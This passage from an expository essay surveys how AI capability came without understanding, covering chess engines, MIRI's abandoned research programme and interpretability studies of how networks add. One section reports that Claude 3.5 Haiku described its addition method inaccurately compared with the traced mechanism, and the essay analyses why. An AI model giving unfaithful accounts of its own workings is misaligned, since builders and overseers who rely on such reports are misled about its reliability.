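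Brooks was right about the ingenuity, and the convolutional network is a difficult case for Sutton, who lists symmetries among the things people should stop building in. But a later result supported Sutton. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that a transformer with much less built-in knowledge of images could match or beat convolutional networks after training on about 300 million pictures. It did worse when trained on much less data. The built-in knowledge had substituted for data and computation, which was very useful while those were scarce. But it was knowledge about images in general and did not include a method for telling a cat from a dog.

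### Three ways to judge a chess position

Chess gives a clearer comparison, because programmers have tried both approaches on the same task and measured the difference.

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it needs a way to search through moves and a way to estimate how good a position is where the search stops. Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black's two replies to A leave White with estimated scores of +3 and −1, and the two replies to B leave scores of +1 and 0. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −1, B is worth 0, and White should play B.

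A program that examines B first can save some work. Once it reaches the −1 under A, A must be worse than B, so the program can skip the remaining replies to A. Programmers can prove that this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value that the search assigns to the best move. The proof relies on two opponents taking turns and wanting opposite results, and it requires no knowledge of good chess.

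IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, later reported that its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board and gave each a value, and that people had set the large majority of those values by hand. The machine examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second.

Both sides of the argument about understanding cite Deep Blue. Sutton counts it as a victory for massive search over attempts to capture how people understand chess. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present it as an AI that people fully understand, since anyone with the code can see what each piece does and how it relates to the rest. Both descriptions are fair, because "understanding intelligence" can mean understanding the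 program one has built or having a theory of how a human player thinks. Deep Blue required only the first. Its engineers understood their program but had no theory of how Kasparov thought.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, had no hand-written evaluation. Its builders gave it the rules but no human games. By playing against itself, it trained a neural network to estimate the result from a given position and list promising moves. In the full 2018 report, Silver and colleagues described a 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8, a version of the leading open-source program that still used a hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. The network was evidently directing the search to a much better selection of moves.

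With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57.45 per cent. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a player who is *d* points stronger should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so this result corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. But the match compared whole systems on different hardware, so it couldn't isolate the value of the learned evaluation.

Stockfish's developers later ran a test much closer to a controlled experiment. The program's hand-written evaluation encoded years of human judgement about pawns and king safety. In August 2020 they added a neural network that could replace it, and tested the program with and without the network. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points, even though the network took longer to compute than the formulas it replaced. By the February 2024 release, the program no longer needed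 the hand-written evaluation, and the developers removed it entirely.

People still designed much of the program. It kept its search, including the pruning and many hand-written rules about which moves to search more deeply. Yu Nasu had designed the network's structure in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so that a typical move would change only a few of the network's inputs and the program could update its earlier calculation without starting again. The network, which replaced the designed evaluation, learned from scores that engine searches had assigned to millions of positions, so the designed search helped to train it.

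Even explicit search isn't necessary for strong play. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on 10 million games, using scores from Stockfish 16. It chose its moves without searching a tree of positions, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster strength. It was still weaker than Stockfish, and its training depended on a designed component, the search Stockfish used to produce the scores.

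Chess supports Sutton fairly well, although its surviving designed parts are sophisticated and didn't survive by chance. Programmers could design the search because they could state the rules of the game completely. MIRI (2018) makes a related point in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, that Deep Blue and AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner, worked within a game board and not with the whole world. Nobody can write down the rules of an office or a hospital in the same way, so the success of designed search in chess doesn't show that people could design its equivalent elsewhere.

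### MIRI's attempt at new foundations

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded under another name in 2000, tried to develop an alternative to existing training methods. They had begun with theoretical work on how a machine that is part of the world it reasons about would ideally reason. Such a machine must, for example, assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove, and reason reliably about machines more powerful than itself.

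Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's funding of technical AI safety research, examined that earlier work at length and set out his doubts in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that the existing theories were unsatisfying, but he found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an actual AI system. He thought early advanced AI would probably not fit the theory's concepts, especially if it resembled the machine learning of the time. If the theory reached maturity, he gave it roughly a 20 per cent chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other work on the problem, and about 10 per cent after allowing for other research. He had more hope for training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

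By then MIRI had started a second programme alongside its theoretical work. In 2018, MIRI described the aim as entirely new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", as an alternative to gradient descent. "Alignability" means that people could reliably direct the system at the goals they intended. The researchers also looked for parts of cognition that would be transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that suits close mathematical reasoning about what a program does.

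MIRI wanted methods as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but it did not promise to match machine learning in speed, efficiency or ease of use. It warned that the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. It measured progress mainly by whether its researchers became less confused, and it admitted that they had to judge this largely by abstract argument, with few demonstrations. It also kept the technical details private.

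That account shows that MIRI thought other people could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability, without understanding it. Soares, under whose name it appeared, wrote that humanity didn't need coherent concepts of optimisation to "hill-climb its way to AGI". Evolution had already produced human intelligence without any such concepts. MIRI's staff feared that others would do the same, and the programme was an attempt to understand such systems in time.

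Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The work stopped partly because it was going too slowly to affect how people would build the first AGI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and many, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it.

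This result is limited evidence for either side. A small group worked on the problem for about three years, and because it didn't publish the details, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. The failure is a reason not to expect transparent foundations soon, particularly because the people who gave up had more faith in the idea than almost anyone else, but it doesn't show that such foundations are impossible. Builders who don't require them before starting will also finish ahead of those who do.

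### What remains of the claim

We now know that people can build a system that does something well without knowing how it does it. Evolution had produced minds without a designer's understanding, but nobody could be sure that people would manage the same with affordable computers. Training has since produced networks that play chess better than any person, and language models that converse, write programs and do arithmetic. Their builders understood data, hardware and what makes training stable, though they learned much of that by trial and error.

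The success of trained AI hasn't settled whether understanding intelligence first would have been a better route. Hand-written AI stalled while trained AI advanced, but researchers pursued the two approaches with very unequal amounts of computation and, in recent years, money. It also hasn't settled whether a compact theory of intelligence exists, because we would expect success without a theory if none existed, and also if one existed but nobody had found it.

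Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this in their 2025 restatement. They say that years of trying to understand intelligence led to dead ends, and that progress came from "growing" AIs instead. They still think intelligence can be understood in principle. Their most interesting reason is that there must be some common pattern behind different skills. A bee's brain equips it for life in a hive but not for building dams, whereas humans with much the same genes as those who chipped handaxes went on to invent nuclear reactors. They argue that this would be very surprising if every skill needed its own machinery.

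There is probably a pattern, but it might be in how brains learn and not in what they contain after learning. Sutton would expect the same versatility from a fairly simple learning method that picks up endless detail. A scientist could then understand the method completely and still be unable to explain how a particular brain or network designs a reactor.

Their examples of progress leave a similar gap. They mention the Solomonoff prior, which gives a precise meaning to the rule that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. Roughly, it weights each hypothesis by the length of the computer programs that would generate its predictions, so that every extra binary digit of program halves the weight. A program 10 digits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight (2¹⁰ = 1,024). This answers an old philosophical question, but in Marr's terms it belongs to the computational level,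 since it describes ideal reasoning. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, so someone who wants to build a reasoner still has to find an algorithm.

Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a model like ChatGPT may have no short and complete description, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread over a thousand places. They compare it to a burning log. People may never be able to predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away, but they have learned what fire is and how to control it. The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the facts a builder most needs about a trained model are like the chemistry of fire or the path of an ember.

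They add that the book's main warning doesn't depend on the answer. A machine that no human could ever understand might still kill everyone, but only if its builders could make it without understanding it. The characters in *Artificial Addition* hoped to build their machine that way, and in 2007 Yudkowsky thought this was like firing blindfolded at a distant target. In the 2025 account, whether people can understand intelligence matters mainly for what they should do after they stop the race to build it.

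## How does a network that was never given a method add two numbers?

Researchers have examined the internals of some of the networks that learned to add, to find out what method they use. They know most about a very small network that does only one kind of addition. Their accounts of language models are less complete, and different accounts describe some of the same models quite differently.

### A small network that learns late

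Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network received each number as a separate label, with no digits and nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Within about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised them but still did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

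By then the network must have had some general method, which Nanda and colleagues identified from its weights and internal activity.

### Adding by turning a dial

The method resembles adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where each hour takes up 30 degrees. Measured from the 12 at the top, seven o'clock is at 210 degrees and eight o'clock is at 240. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or three o'clock. This is correct because 7 + 8 = 15, which is 3 more than 12.

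A network has no dial, but it can store a position on one as two numbers, the cosine and the sine of the angle. For seven o'clock these are −0.87 and −0.5, and for eight o'clock they are −0.5 and −0.87. School trigonometry then gives the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For seven and eight, the first line comes to 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second to 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or three o'clock. So the network can add two angles just by multiplying and adding the numbers it has stored.

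To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate *c* a score:

score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

Here *p* is the number of places on the dial, 2π is a full turn in radians, and *k* is the number of places from one number to the next. An ordinary clock has *p* = 12 and *k* = 1. The right answer scores 1, because the cosine of zero is 1, and every other candidate scores less. For 7 + 8 on the clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

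With 113 places, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, and the candidates next to the right answer score 0.998. Small errors anywhere in the network could make one of them score higher than the right answer. A larger *k* moves consecutive numbers further apart. With *k* = 14, the candidates one above and one below the right answer score only 0.71. But eight steps of 14 places make 112, one short of a full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. Every other *k* has the same problem. Because 113 is prime, the 113 numbers always fill all 113 places, so some wrong answer is always next to the correct one.

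The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that is close to the right answer on one dial is usually far from it on another. The table shows the result if all five dials count equally.

| Error in the answer | Score with *k* = 14 | Score with *k* = 35 | All five scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
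| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 16. The right answer now leads by 2.41, whereas with a single dial it leads by less than 0.002.

### Evidence for the dials

A method can give all the right answers without being the one the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues looked for traces of the method inside the network. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into regular waves, to the values the network stores for each of the 113 numbers. The stored values had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five.

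The products from the trigonometric formulas also appeared in the network. For the dial with *k* = 14, one combination of neurons was close to 44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B, which is almost exactly a multiple of cos(A + B). The scoring formula, with a fitted weight for each dial, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output.

Interventions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose considerably, but when they deleted everything except the five, it fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. They also removed from the neurons' activity the ten directions that carry a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. That is worse than the loss of about 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) that a network would have if it gave all 113 answers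 the same probability.

Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same method with three or four dials each, but with different values of *k*. Someone who knew these results could therefore predict the method another such network would learn, but not its frequencies.

The jump in accuracy was also less sudden than it looked. Once the researchers knew which frequencies mattered, they went back through training and measured how well the network did with only those frequencies and without them. The network memorised the training pairs first. Over the next 8,000 passes the dials formed gradually, while accuracy on the unseen pairs barely changed. Then weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped.

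Nanda and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours the dials because memorising takes more weight for every extra pair, whereas the dials need the same amount however many pairs there are. The other runs fit this explanation. Networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs generalised straight away, and those trained on 10 or 20 per cent still hadn't after 40,000 passes. Without weight decay or some other restraint, the networks never generalised.

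In the argument over sudden abilities in large language models, both sides had only test scores as evidence. In the addition network, researchers could watch the mechanism form before the scores jumped, but only because they already knew what to look for. They could not predict when the jump would come.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) supports the basic finding with networks that learned modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. The networks still solved the problems when the researchers kept only the average activity and five Fourier components, and they needed those components.

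### The same task, a different method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In another, they fixed the attention so that it always drew equally on both numbers. Both became perfectly accurate and stored the numbers in circles, but only the ordinary transformer used the clock method.

Combining two angles means multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a transformer can do conveniently with attention. The network with fixed attention used the average of the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 2 lies in the direction of half past one, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 3. The point halfway between 7 and 8 lies in the opposite direction. All six pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on this line through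 the centre, and pairs that add up to 4 have theirs on a line 15 degrees further round. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza, because the lines divide the disc into slices, and the other method the Clock. A Pizza network only has to work out which slice the midpoint is in, and it can do that with absolute values, which its simple units compute easily.

The Pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, and a little noise can push their midpoint into the wrong slice. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when its two numbers are far apart on the circle, while a Clock network's confidence shouldn't depend on the distance.

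The researchers used this difference to tell the two methods apart. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its output and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because a pair of numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on the others.

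Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention strength between the levels used in the two designs. The networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on their width. As with the sorting networks, the builders' settings influenced which method a network learned.

Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks met the researchers' strict test for storing numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in twisted three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left those methods for later study. By contrast, every network that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay and that learned to generalise used some version of the dials. The two results are compatible, since Zhong and colleagues tried a much wider range of designs. But researchers cannot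 assume that a network adds like a clock without examining it.

### Circles in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, along with everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for dials in three medium-sized models, which they tested on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025). GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. Each model reads a number this small as a single token, the unit of text it processes, so it doesn't receive the digits separately.

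Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent each number by its position along a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

One example is 36 + 59. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit takes up 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees (six units round) and 59 is at 324 (nine units). The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. The angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

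The larger circle would be enough on its own if the model were perfectly precise. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the smaller circle they are 36 degrees apart, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit. The straight line can help separate 95 from 195, which share the same position on all four circles.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum, replaced its internal activity for the first number with activity representing a different number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. The real activity for the new number raised the score by up to 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix alone, which uses nine values, raised it by up to 7.21. A general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by up to 6.13, and a smooth curve without circles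 by up to 3.09. So the helix holds most of the information about a number that the model uses in addition.

They also traced the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together at the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

They conclude that all three models use the Clock method, which goes slightly beyond their evidence. They couldn't isolate the step in which the model makes one helix out of two, and they only suppose that it uses the trigonometric formulas. The networks that learned the Pizza method also had circles, so circles alone don't show how a model combines its numbers. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, which suggests that the models store other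 information about numbers.

### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They claim that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make certain answers more likely, rather than with a proper algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

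The researchers replaced parts of a model's activity with activity from a different sum to see which parts changed the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the total in those layers, were enough for any one operation, such as addition or subtraction. The researchers plotted which sums activated each neuron. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded when the first number was even. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule, although people had written the list of rules and an overlap of only about 60 per cent counted as a match.

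Several loose rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68 the neuron for 150 to 180 is active, along with two invented for this example, one for 140 to 165 and one for answers ending in 8. The first rule leaves 31 candidates, and adding the second leaves 16, from 150 to 165. Only 158 ends in 8. In a real model, each rule slightly raises the scores of some candidates rather than eliminating the others, and the right answer scores highest because more of the rules raise its score.

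When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent. It fell less on other sums. They also chose neurons for each sum, and switching off 25 of these per layer in Pythia-6.9B brought accuracy close to zero. The same happened in every earlier version of the model they tested, back to the first that was reasonably good at arithmetic. The rules had built up gradually during training, with no sign of a different method before them.

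The researchers also looked at why the model sometimes gets a sum wrong. On average, more rules applied to those sums than to the ones it got right, although they had expected fewer. Together, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support. This explanation is fairly weak, because the difference was small and nobody could use it to predict which sums a model will get wrong.

### Two paths to 95

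*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes in detail. The Anthropic researchers train a more readable "replacement model", here with 30 million features, to imitate the original. For a given prompt, they graph which features affected which others, then test parts of the graph by intervening on the original model. They estimate that the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

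For 36 + 59, the graph shows two paths working in parallel. One path uses the rough size of the two numbers to estimate a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Children learn to add the 6 and the 9 first, write down 5, and carry 1 to the tens. The traced mechanism has no separate carrying step, because the rough estimate already takes both full numbers into account. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true total. If this description is right, the model's mistakes on such sums should tend to be off by exactly ten, with the last digit correct. Frequent answers of 94 or 96 would be evidence against it.

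### Do these accounts conflict?

The papers by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Nikankin and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. The first mainly describes how the models store numbers, while the second describes the neurons that respond to them. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 could be reading the circle that repeats every 10, one that responds to even numbers the circle that repeats every 2, and one that responds to a range the straight line or the largest circle. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit either description, since one handles size and the other handles the last digit.

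*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides some direct support for this reading. In the Llama model it examines, only a small share of the neurons take part in addition, and they fall into groups that match the periods of the circles. The study also located the circles using ordinary sums, then altered them while the model worked on cyclic problems, in which counting wraps round as it does with the months of the year. The model's answers changed to match. The model apparently uses its machinery for ordinary base-10 addition even when a cycle of 12 would suit the problem better.

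Researchers still disagree about how the model reaches its answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe many separate rules whose effects add up to produce an answer, and they consider the circles only part of the mechanism. The helix in the middle layers of GPT-J is good evidence that the model represents the sum before it answers. But nobody has shown how those layers build that representation, and they might do so with a bag of heuristics. Researchers would have to isolate that step to settle the question.

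*Convergent Evolution* (2026) helps to explain why circles appear. Suppose a model writes long numbers in groups of three digits and has to add 1,742 and 3,615. The last group of the answer comes from 742 + 615 = 1,357, which leaves 357 once the thousand is carried. This is addition modulo 1,000, so an ordinary sum includes a clock problem. Networks trained from scratch on sums like these developed circular representations. When the whole answer fitted into one token, several strategies were possible, and whether circles appeared depended on the optimiser, the version of gradient descent the builders had chosen. The paper also reports that similar representations of numbers can function in fundamentally different ways in different models.

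How a model splits numbers into tokens also limits how far the other results apply. The detailed studies of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama used only numbers that fit into a single token. Both research teams point out that a model that processes each digit as a separate token, as Gemma-2-9B does, may need a different method. Their results are therefore of little help in explaining how a language model adds two ten-digit numbers.

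### How the model describes its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method, which schools teach, does give 95, but it isn't the mechanism the researchers had traced.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model acquired the two abilities separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Nothing obvious in this process would make the explanation match the mechanism.

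The reply isn't good evidence of deception, since there is no sign that the model had access to the true account and chose to hide it. We also can't infer much from it about cases where a model writes out the carrying steps before it answers. In those cases, each digit the model writes becomes part of the input for the next step, so the written method may produce the result.

When the model answers at once, though, its description could mislead a builder. The school method works for numbers of any length, so the builder would expect the model to be as reliable on long sums as on short ones. Combining a rough estimate with a last digit gives no reason to expect this, because the longer the total, the more digits the estimate has to get right.

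## When is a description of a network its real causal structure?

Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it added 36 and 59 by the school method, which is clear and gives the right answer, but researchers traced a different method inside the model. Researchers can also give a plausible but wrong account of a model's computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, says that one key challenge is telling a model's actual computation from a story that people have imposed on it. It adds that the field has no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful or complete.

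A wrong explanation of a model does the most harm when the model is given an unfamiliar input. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, which matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone, a mistake that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed. Someone who plausibly believed that CLIP recognised apples by their colour and shape would have expected the label to make no difference. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

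Researchers test a description of a network by comparing its predictions with the results of interventions. Usually they either remove a part of the network or replace that part's activity with its activity on a different input.

### Removing a part

Researchers usually remove a part by setting its activity to zero, or to its average, and running the network again. If performance drops, the network needs that part for the task. This test was persuasive for the network that adds modulo 113 because the researchers had worked out from trigonometry which ten directions should matter. Researchers learn much less from removal without such a hypothesis.

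Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in early machines such as the Apple I. Engineers had designed every part of it, and a later team had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections from photographs of the chip. The simulated chip could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could record or destroy any part of it, and they knew what a correct answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction and decodes it. If the instruction is to add two stored numbers, the processor switches on an arithmetic unit, which contains an adder made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder outputs a sum and a carry, and is built from logic gates that each consist of a few transistors.

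The methods didn't recover this design. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These 385 transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that a particular game may or may not need, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

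"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that removing parts would have revealed more if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation. Researchers can arrange this with neural networks, for example by giving a model only sums. So I don't think the study shows that trained networks will be hard to understand. But it does show that a complete wiring diagram and unlimited freedom to remove parts aren't enough to understand even a machine that undergraduates learn to understand when someone tells them its design.

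### Where a mechanism ends

Removing a part also requires deciding which parts to consider. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit whose diagram left out some of the parts that mattered.

Thompson used artificial evolution to configure 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and which neighbours it connected to. The circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz signal and another for a 10 kHz signal. Engineers would normally use a clock to time the signal, but the chip had none. Each cell also reacted in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the signals. Thompson began with 50 random strings, tested each on the real chip, and bred the next generation mainly from the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

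Thompson then traced every wired path that led to the output, and found that only about half the cells were on one. To learn which cells the circuit used, he held their outputs constant, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells whose outputs he couldn't hold constant without making the circuit worse. A few of these had no wired path to the output. One had an output that no other cell received, yet holding it constant made the circuit much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

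A neural network in software shouldn't surprise researchers in quite this way, because its numbers affect one another only through arithmetic that the program specifies. But researchers usually explain a behaviour with a circuit of selected parts and treat everything else as background, and they can choose the wrong parts. They can also miss parts whose effects are small individually. When Thompson held some of the cells in one corner constant, the damage was too slight for his automatic test to detect, but it was obvious once he had held all of them constant. Similarly, a researcher who removes a network's components one at a time might wrongly dismiss a large group that each contribute a little.

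### Swapping a value

Removing part of a network shows whether that part matters, but not what it represents. To test what it represents, researchers use a more specific method called an interchange intervention.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*, with one part holding *a* + *b*. The network outputs 9 for the input 2, 3, 4 and 12 for the input 6, 1, 5. On the second input, the part should hold 7. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 2, 3, 4 again but replaces the part's activity with its activity from the run on 6, 1, 5. If the claim is right, the network should now output 7 + 4 = 11, which is not the correct sum for either input. If the part holds something other than *a* + *b*, the output should be different.

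| What the part really holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 8 |
| *a* only | 13 |
| the complete sum | 12 |
| nothing the network uses | 9 |

A single swap can mislead. If the second input had been 5, 1, 7, the answer after the swap would have been 10 whether the part held *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the simple program's.

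The theory behind the test is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks from earlier work by Beckers and Halpern. It treats an algorithm as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables determine which others. A map translates states of the network into values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two match under this map when they run normally, and still match whenever someone changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change in the network.

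The map is necessary because a network seldom stores a value in a single neuron. Suppose one neuron holds (*a* + *b*) − *c*, another holds 2*c*, and the network adds them. The neurons hold 1 and 8 on the inputs 2, 3, 4, and they hold 2 and 10 on the inputs 6, 1, 5. If the researcher runs the first inputs but gives the first neuron its value from the second run, the network answers 2 + 8 = 10. The test fails because replacing *a* + *b* should give 7 + 4 = 11. But the first neuron plus half the second always equals *a* + *b*. If the researcher changes that combination from 5 to 7 and leaves the second neuron at 8, the first becomes 3 and the network answers 11.

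Nobody could find such combinations by hand in a large network. Geiger and colleagues use gradient descent to adjust the map until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts. So a search produces part of the explanation as well as the network itself, and it can find a map that scores well for the wrong reasons.

### Many explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation of a network can pass such tests. They chose networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

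A network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 through several combinations of simpler logical steps. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either. The researchers listed 56 such algorithms for a network of this depth and tested two of them with swaps. Both passed, and the researchers found 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons with perfect accuracy.

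The researchers also worked in the other direction. They first looked for smaller parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85 of these circuits. For each circuit, they then looked for logical steps that matched the activity of its neurons, and found about 536 consistent interpretations on average. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, most of them incompatible with one another.

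Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If a researcher counts anything above 0.2 as "on", the neuron detects that at least one input is 1. If the threshold is 0.7, it detects that both inputs are 1. Both readings correctly describe the same activity, but they belong to different algorithms.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. But the number fell as networks had to learn more logical functions at once, up to about four, presumably because they had fewer neurons to spare.

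I think XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which give an explanation few chances to fail. A task like addition gives it many more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ greatly from language models, but say anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale needs to show why. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

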